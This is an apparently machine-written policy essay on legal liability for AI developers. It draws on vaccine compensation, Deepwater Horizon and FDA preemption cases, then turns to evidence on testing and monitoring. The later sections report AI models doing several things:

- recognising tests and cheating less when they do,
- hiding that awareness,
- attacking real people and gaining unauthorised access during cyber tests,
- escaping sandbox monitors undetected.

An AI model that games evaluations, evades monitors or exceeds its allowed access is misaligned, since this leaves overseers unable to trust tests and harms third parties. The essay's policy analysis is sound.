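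Dean Ball's proposal to protect certified AI developers from some lawsuits would create a similar safe harbour. It could influence developers more than Maine's influenced doctors, because a single suit could cost a developer far more. But medical guidelines summarise years of trials on similar patients, whereas a guideline for testing last year's AI models may not work well for this year's. A developer could follow it exactly and still release something dangerous.

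### The vaccine makers who left

In the 1980s many American parents sued the manufacturers of DTP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, because they believed it had caused brain damage in their children. A 1982 television documentary had spread this fear. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), parents filed nine product-liability suits over the vaccine between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped making it. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales, and the country ran short of vaccine when Lederle had production problems in 1984.

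Much of the brain damage probably had another cause. In 2006 Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 patients whose illness had been attributed to vaccination and found that 11 had mutations in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy. The lawsuits had nonetheless endangered the supply of a vaccine that protected millions of children from whooping cough.

Congress responded in 1986 with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act. Injured people must first claim from a federal fund, and don't have to prove that anyone was careless. A table lists injuries for each vaccine and the time within which they must appear. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus vaccine, for example, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. People with other injuries must prove that the vaccine caused them. Specialised judicial officers decide the claims, and the programme usually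 pays the claimant's lawyers even if the claim fails. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The fund has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988, and lawsuits no longer threaten the supply of childhood vaccines.

Claims under the programme can still be difficult. More than 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism, and the programme rejected their test cases in 2009 and 2010 after years of hearings. Families have only three years from the first symptom to file. Compensation for pain and suffering is still capped at $250,000, the limit Congress set in 1986. With inflation, that limit would be roughly $750,000 today.

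Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures after a DTP vaccination in 1992. A month before her parents applied for federal compensation, the government removed her condition from the table of injuries presumed to be caused by vaccines, and the compensation programme rejected their claim. They then sued the manufacturer, arguing that it should have sold a safer design. The Supreme Court held that the 1986 act barred all such claims. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that nobody would now make sure that manufacturers kept improving their vaccines as the science advanced, because the FDA does not require them to use the safest possible design.

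The tax doesn't fill that gap. Until 1997 it was $4.56 for a dose of DTP and 29 cents for polio vaccine, which roughly reflected how much harm Congress expected from each. Since then the rate has been the same however many injuries a vaccine causes, so a manufacturer that makes its vaccine safer pays no less tax.

A similar fund for AI would work best for frequent accidents of moderate size. The vaccine programme has paid out about half as much in almost four decades as Cedar's $10 billion cyberattack would cost. A developer's contributions would also have to rise with the danger of its models, or the fund would remove a reason to make them safer.

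### Deepwater Horizon

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing eleven men. Oil escaped from BP's Macondo well for 87 days. The crew had been sealing the well with cement so that the rig could leave. Before removing the heavy drilling mud that held back the oil and gas, they ran a negative pressure test, which checks whether the cement and steel lining are keeping oil and gas out. A contradictory reading counts as a failed test.

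Judge Carl Barbier reconstructed what happened next in *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law, Phase One Trial* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2014). BP's supervisor on the rig, Don Vidrine, accepted the test despite conflicting pressure readings, which he later described to investigators as "squirrely". About an hour later Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer in Houston, told him in effect that the test could not count as a success. When their call ended at 9:02 that evening, they still had about 36 minutes to stop before oil and gas rose past the safety valves on the seabed. The crew paused at 9:08 for an unrelated check, and at 9:14 Vidrine ordered them to carry on. The first explosion came at 9:49.

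Barbier's reasoning resembled Hand's formula. A blowout could kill people and pollute the sea, Macondo was one of BP's riskiest wells, and Hafle himself had little confidence in the cement. Repeating the test would have been an extremely light burden by comparison. Barbier therefore found that both men's conduct was an extreme departure from reasonable care and so grossly negligent. BP argued that gross negligence also requires awareness of the danger, but this did not help the company because Barbier found that the two men had also been reckless. They knew facts that would have made the danger obvious to a reasonable person in the industry.

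The judge also found that eight careless decisions by BP, including skipping a check on the cement, contributed to the blowout and together amounted to gross negligence, even if none did by itself. BP had made three of these decisions to save money. He assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean, which ran the rig, and 3% to Halliburton, the cement contractor.

The finding raised BP's maximum penalty under the Clean Water Act from $1,100 per barrel to $4,300, the limit for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, according to Marine Link's *BP Bid to Cut Gulf Spill fine Denied* (2015). The government estimated that 4.19 million barrels had spilled, while BP estimated 2.45 million. Barbier set the figure at 3.19 million in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law, Phase Two Trial* (2015). BP's maximum penalty was therefore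 $13.7 billion instead of $3.5 billion. The company agreed to pay $5.5 billion, or about $1,700 per barrel, as part of a $20.8 billion settlement announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP*.

Penalties of this size should have been enough to make BP repeat the test. If the delay had cost $500,000, avoiding a $5.5 billion penalty would have justified the delay whenever the chance of a blowout was above 1 in 11,000. But Vidrine and Hafle had to decide, and neither would have paid the penalty. Prosecutors later dropped manslaughter charges against Vidrine, who received ten months' probation for a pollution offence.

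BP also avoided punitive damages because of a lenient legal rule. Barbier thought its employees' conduct deserved them, but the federal appeals court for his region generally allows them only if a policy-making official took part in or approved the misconduct, or if it came from company policy. Vidrine and Hafle were not senior enough to count as policy-making officials. Barbier noted that the looser rule used by federal courts on the West Coast would have allowed punitive damages for the same acts. The Clean Water Act penalty had no such restriction, because in 1990 Congress had removed a requirement to show that managers knew of the misconduct.

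Halliburton benefited from the rules on causation. Its cement mixture was unstable, and after the blowout it destroyed computer simulations of the cement job. Barbier called its conduct "egregious" but assigned it no fault for the cement, because he concluded that the instability had not caused the blowout. Halliburton's 3% share of the fault was for failing to notice warning signs in the well.

Reckless people escape liability by luck even more often. If the cement had held that night, Vidrine's order would have been just as reckless, but no court would have heard of it. Most dangerous decisions turn out well, so liability after the event doesn't reach them.

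### Approval as a defence

Charles Riegel was having a blocked artery widened in 1996 when a balloon catheter burst inside it, and he needed emergency bypass surgery. The label warned against using the catheter in his type of artery, and his doctor had inflated it beyond its rated pressure. Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that the FDA's approval of the catheter barred the couple's claims that its design and label were unsafe.

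A year later the Court decided the opposite for drugs in *Wyeth v. Levine*. Diana Levine, a guitarist, had lost part of her arm after a clinician injected her with Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug, and some of the drug entered an artery. The FDA had approved the drug and its label, which warned of this danger, but a Vermont jury found the warning too weak. The Supreme Court upheld the jury's $6.7 million award, as JURIST's *Supreme Court rules state law not preempted in drug labeling case* (2009) reported.

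The main difference is in the statutes. When Congress began requiring approval for medical devices in 1976, it prohibited states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court treated an ordinary duty of care as such a requirement. Congress never passed a similar clause for prescription drugs, so Wyeth had to argue that state lawsuits conflicted with the FDA's work. The justices rejected that argument partly because a drug company could strengthen a warning without first getting the FDA's permission. Medtronic needed that permission for any change affecting its catheter's safety.

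The FDA's scrutiny doesn't explain why devices and drugs are treated differently. FDAnews' *Ruling on Devices Could Signal ‘Big Win’ for Drugmakers* cites a commentator who observed that the Court's description of device approval closely resembles the process for new drugs. Scrutiny does matter among devices, however. Full approval, on which the FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours per application, protects the manufacturer, but clearance based on similarity to an older device does not. In 2005, the agency fully approved 32 devices and cleared 3,148 based on similarity.

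According to the New York Times, Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the *Riegel* opinion, argued that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients a device has helped, who "are not represented in court". This is a good reason to expect false positives from juries. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, found it hard to believe that Congress had silently taken away so many injured people's right to sue, as KFF Health News' *Supreme Court Rules FDA Approval of Certain Medical Devices Protects Manufacturers* reports.

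Because of *Riegel*, a federal judge in 2009 dismissed patients' lawsuits over the Sprint Fidelis, a Medtronic wire that connected a defibrillator to the heart. Medtronic had stopped selling the wire in October 2007 because it could fracture and either give patients violent shocks or fail to deliver a needed one. About 268,000 people had received one. The FDA had approved it as a change to an existing product, without requiring a new clinical trial. Despite the dismissal, Medtronic later settled.

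The rule for drugs treats identical products differently. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court barred failure-to-warn claims against makers of generic drugs, who must copy the brand-name label. A patient injured by brand-name Phenergan could therefore sue over its warning, but one injured by an identical generic could not.

A compliance defence also depends on what the regulator knew. Michigan passed a law in 1995 protecting makers of FDA-approved drugs from liability unless they had deceived the agency to get approval. Federal courts then disagreed about whether a state court could decide that the FDA had been deceived, and the Supreme Court split 4 to 4 on the question in 2008. Michigan repealed the protection in 2023. A law giving AI developers a similar defence would need a workable way to deny it to a company that hid test results.

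### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Error it reduces | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | False positives, because people know in advance what counts as careful | More false negatives if the approved standard is weak or out of date |
| No-fault fund | False positives, because nobody has to be found careless before a victim is paid | Less reason to improve safety, unless contributions rise with the danger |
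| Graded penalties | False negatives, because the worst conduct costs more without making ordinary mistakes ruinous | Long disputes over how culpable someone was, and no penalty for reckless conduct that happens to do no harm |
| Compliance defence | False positives from juries that see only the injured | Victims cannot use the courts to correct a regulator's mistake |

Graded penalties are the easiest of these to add to existing AI laws. California's SB 53 sets the same $1 million maximum fine for a company that misses a deadline as for one that knowingly ignores its own safety rules. The legislature could keep that limit for ordinary breaches and set a much higher one for reckless breaches, including those that cause no damage.

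A compliance defence would be harder to justify for frontier models than for medical devices, because no American agency yet examines these models as the FDA examined Medtronic's catheter. A developer can cross a compute threshold and publish a framework without anyone outside the company checking whether its model is safe.

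## Evidence that would make the line more accurate

An agency that examined frontier models as closely as the FDA examined Medtronic's catheter would need to estimate the three quantities in Hand's formula: the probability of harm, its size and the cost of precautions. A court deciding between negligence and recklessness would also need to know what the developer knew. In 2026 researchers, companies and governments published new evidence on all four points, but some of the most useful figures are still missing, such as how often tests fail to detect a dangerous model.

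### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose 10% of new models have a dangerous capability. A test flags 90% of the models that have it (the test's sensitivity) and clears 80% of those that don't (its specificity). Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 90 of them along with 180 of the 900 harmless ones. A flagged model has a 90 in 270 chance of being dangerous, or about 33%. The test clears 730 models, ten of them dangerous, so a cleared model has about a 1.4% chance of being dangerous.

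Without testing, a regulator using the earlier 2% cut-off would restrict all 1,000 models, because 10% is above the cut-off. A positive result doesn't change that decision. The test is worth running because a negative result puts a model below the cut-off, so the regulator can let it go ahead.

Now suppose that dangerous models behave differently when they recognise a test, and sensitivity falls to 50%. The test then clears 770 models, 50 of them dangerous, so a cleared model has a 6.5% chance of being dangerous and the regulator should keep restricting it. With these figures, a clean result justifies lifting the restriction only if sensitivity is above about 85%.

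Repeating a weak test helps if its errors are independent. Four clean results at 50% sensitivity would then lower the probability to 1.7%. But a model that recognises the first test will probably recognise the other three, so repeating the test would add almost nothing.

The starting figure matters too. If 30% of new models had the capability, a clean result on the better test would leave a 5% chance of danger, so a test that could clear this year's models might not clear next year's, even if it were just as accurate. Training compute is too weak a proxy for danger to set the starting figure by itself. Results from a model's immediate predecessors are probably a better guide.

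A developer could measure sensitivity by training some copies of a model to have a known capability and hide it, then asking testers who don't know which copies these are to find them. If the testers found 18 out of 20, the best estimate of sensitivity would be 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be as low as 70%. At 70%, a model in which testers found nothing would still have a 4% chance of being dangerous. The developer would need more than 200 of these trained copies for a 90% result to show with reasonable confidence that the true figure was above 85%. Even then, a model that hides a capability without being trained to might hide it better than one that was.

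*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the research group Transluce, describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and examine how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. If outsiders found that a test catches most of this behavior, regulators could let companies rely on a clean result from it, but if they found that it misses much of it, regulators should require safeguards even for models that pass.

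### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often suspect that someone is testing them. In 96% of runs in one set of tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The result comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which concludes that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

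A model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or behave the same way regardless, so the 96% figure doesn't show that the tests failed. Researchers also need to know how much the suspicion changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark. Adding the line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

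The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But a drop of that size would make many tests much less reliable. A tester who runs the task ten times has a 98% chance of catching a model that cheats 34% of the time, but only a 52% chance of catching one that cheats 7% of the time. This fall in sensitivity is close to the one in the example above.

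Anthropic has looked for the same effect in its models by examining their internal signals during simulated scenarios and scoring whether awareness of being tested shaped a real choice. Its researchers found that it did in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic could find out by suppressing the relevant signals and rerunning the scenarios.

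Regulators and companies can't assume that models behave better in safety tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results a lot if the description was right and worsened them a lot if it was wrong. A model that misunderstands a test may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

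Cheating can have the same effect in tests of ability, because a model that exploits a flaw in a task can seem to have an ability it lacks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. These false alarms lower a test's specificity, which also makes its clean results less reliable. If specificity in the example fell to 50% and sensitivity stayed at 90%, a cleared model would have a 2.2% chance of being dangerous, just above the cut-off.

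Testers can't solve the problem by discarding the runs in which a model mentions its suspicions, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer tests (72%) and disclosed it more often (11%). Models can also do more of their thinking without writing it down. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in AISI's tests had managed only problems that would take about six minutes at most.

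*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises against excusing a model's bad behaviour because the model thought nothing was real. During an AISI cyber test in July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers recreated the test, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

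Apollo Research (2026) points out that Europe's Code of Practice already requires companies to design tests that limit deliberate underperformance. The code also requires a safety margin, which could be set by assuming the lowest test sensitivity the evidence allows. A developer that had found 18 of its 20 altered copies would then have to assume a sensitivity of 70%, and its clean result would not be enough. Experiments showing that models behave the same whether or not they expect a test would justify a smaller margin.

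### How much help a model gives

Most studies of how much models add to the harm from biological weapons have measured written plans or answers to questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, gave computer-based tasks to 57 novices, 47 of whom had scientific backgrounds. Such studies are fairly cheap, but they can't show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory.

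*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices do laboratory work in biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks modelled on the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the people judging success did not know who had used AI.

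Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. Because so few succeeded, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks after the trial, and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made people less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely.

If novices using only the internet would cause an expected $100 million of harm a year, a 1.4-fold increase (the central estimate) would add $40 million, and a 2.62-fold increase (the top of the range) would add $162 million. At the bottom of the range, the models would prevent $26 million of harm by giving attackers bad advice. A filter that removed all of this help and cost society $60 million a year would be worth its cost at the top of the range but not at the central estimate. A larger trial could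 narrow the range. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate.

Future trials would also need to use newer models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They expect future trials could find more benefit. Although the 2025 result is good evidence about the models people used that summer, it is therefore weak evidence that a model released in December 2026 is safe.

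If a repeat of the trial found that current models at least doubled novices' success, developers should apply biological safeguards to less capable models than they do now. If it showed that the increase was unlikely to exceed 10%, the case for blocking borderline questions from biology students would be much weaker. Neither result would show how many people a successful attack would kill, which depends on the pathogen and how quickly health services respond. A trial with novices also doesn't measure how much a model would help an expert.

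### Incidents and near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood their instructions and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and nearly hit the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The crash helped persuade the FAA to set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others describe mistakes and close calls, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally won't fine a pilot or suspend a licence over an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA has no power to punish anyone, which makes people more willing to report to it.

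AI has no equivalent. California mostly requires reports of incidents that have already hurt someone, and those reports go to the state, which also enforces the law. Companies and evaluators sometimes publish near misses voluntarily. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains what changed before most testing resumed that autumn. AISI tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. Other evaluators can copy those measures without having an incident of their own.

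A confidential reporting system can't collect incidents that nobody has noticed. Pilots usually know when they have nearly hit a mountain, but an AI developer may not notice that its model has attacked someone, because nobody reviews most of what models do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts in July. The fourth happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August, in transcripts the first search had missed.

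Counting incidents isn't enough to show how likely they are. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, which makes the rate less than one in 100 million. But this second rate is much less informative, because the model probably had no chance to attack anyone in many of the added transcripts. By contrast, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) of AISI's test, where it had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off.

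Incident counts are missing a denominator, the number of runs in which a model had both the means to cause harm and some reason to try. The 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI has admitted would be alarming if they came from 1,000 such runs (8%) and fairly reassuring if they came from ten million (one in 125,000). A regulator would also need to know what share of the runs had been checked, and how often the checks missed incidents the company already knew about.

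Even aviation's reporting system can't supply incident rates, because reports are voluntary and some pilots never send any. Airlines and regulators count flights and flying hours separately. AI developers could similarly use their computer logs to record how many agent runs had internet access, for how long and with which safeguards off. If incidents per thousand such runs rose from one generation of models to the next, regulators should demand stronger containment before training. They could relax the rules if the rate fell and the searches for incidents were at least as thorough. Fewer incidents alone would not justify relaxing them, since the developer might have run fewer tests.

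### The price of a precaution

Companies know how many resources their safeguards use but seldom publish the figures. OpenAI supplied a useful one in August 2026. Its new monitoring system, which reads a model's internal signals as it produces each token, adds roughly 20% to the compute a job needs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI now requires the system for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

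This gives a rough value for B in Hand's formula. A training run at the American compute threshold costs about $140 million at the prices used earlier, so monitoring all of it would add $28 million. If an escape could do $10 billion of damage, the monitoring is worth its cost when it reduces the chance of an escape by more than 0.28 percentage points. For a test that uses $500,000 of compute, monitoring costs $100,000, the figure assumed earlier for OpenAI's July tests.

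The total cost is higher than the price of the extra chips. Staff have to investigate alerts, and at $2 per chip-hour, 100 false alarms that each stopped 25,000 chips for an hour would add about $5 million. If a company can't get more chips, a run of just under four months takes about three weeks longer, and that delay may matter more to the company than $28 million.

Applying Hand's formula also requires an estimate of how much harm the monitor prevents. If the chance of an escape during the $140 million run is 1%, the monitor has to stop at least 28% of escapes to justify its cost. In the most weakly protected simulated sandbox in an AISI experiment, 45% of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without setting off the monitor, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. Monitors caught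 nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. AISI's monitor used only the model's actions, whereas OpenAI's also uses internal signals and may do better.

Once a company publishes what a precaution costs, competitors find it harder to argue in court that they could not afford it. If the monitor's overhead fell from 20% to 2%, it would need to reduce the risk from the large run by only 0.028 percentage points to justify its cost, and leaving it out would be negligent in many more cases. If monitors started missing most escapes, a developer would have better reason to spend the money on isolating the model or delaying the run.

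Even less is known about the downsides of restricting a harmless model. OpenAI could estimate some of them from Daybreak, the programme that gives defenders access to Astra's advanced cyber functions. It could record how long defenders waited for access and how many serious flaws they then fixed. If long waits left many flaws unfixed, the cut-off for withholding those functions should be higher.

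### What the developer knew

Recklessness depends on what someone knew before the harm, so records dated before the harm are much better evidence than later explanations. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not running the new kind of monitoring on the model that attacked Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model's abilities. If that is right, the omission looks more like negligence than recklessness. An estimate of the model's abilities written in June, before the attack, could confirm or contradict his account.

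Anthropic now publishes documents of this kind. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses its models' risks claim by claim and lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". If a Claude model later passed a test by recognising that it was a test, and then caused serious harm, Anthropic could not credibly claim that it had never considered the possibility. But the report would also help the company show that it had investigated the risk and explained why it thought the remaining risk was low.

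An internal warning can prove more, because it shows who received what information and when. A senior manager's written refusal of a cheap precaution would be strong evidence of recklessness, while a vague message that "this feels unsafe" proves much less. After an accident, it's easy to give one accurate warning too much weight. If a company's staff send 400 warnings in a year and only four of the dangers turn out to be real, a lawyer will show the jury one of those four. The company should log every warning and what it did about each, so the jury can see whether it investigated them properly.

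Employees may have to go outside the company if managers ignore them. California's SB 53 protects workers responsible for critical safety risks from retaliation if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and generally have to pass its reports to their officers and directors every quarter. This channel could help a plaintiff with two of the problems in the Hugging Face case, because it brings together warnings that different teams would otherwise hold separately and puts them in front of people senior enough to make the company liable for punitive damages. A whistleblower's report proves only that someone raised the danger, so investigators would still have to find out whether the danger was real and who read about it.

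Each of these records can also hurt the company that creates it, which is why Ramakrishnan fears that liability discourages developers from looking for danger. Suppose a developer could run a $1 million test that has a 10% chance of revealing a problem. By catching the problem early, the test would save the company an expected $3 million in accidents. But a record of the problem would add $50 million to the damages the company could expect to pay if its repair failed, and a 10% chance of creating that record has an expected cost of $5 million. The test would therefore cost the company $6 million and save it only $3 million, so a purely self-interested developer wouldn't run it. If the law protected the record, the test would cost $1 million and be worth running.

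Legislators could adapt aviation's approach to safety reports. If a developer promptly reported a dangerous finding to a neutral body, and fixed the problem or paused the work within a set time, nobody could use the report to prove recklessness or seek a larger penalty. Victims could still sue for negligence and use the underlying logs. A developer that reported the danger but carried on anyway would lose the protection, because otherwise companies could gain immunity for reckless decisions by reporting them first.

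Protection removes one reason for developers not to look for dangers, but it doesn't force them to look, and a developer whose model makes a lot of money might still prefer not to know. The reports would help legislators decide how to respond. If they showed that developers usually knew about a danger and went ahead, the best response would be heavier penalties for recklessness. If they showed that most accidents surprised companies that had never run the relevant test, legislators should make the test compulsory and treat skipping it as a violation even when nothing goes wrong.
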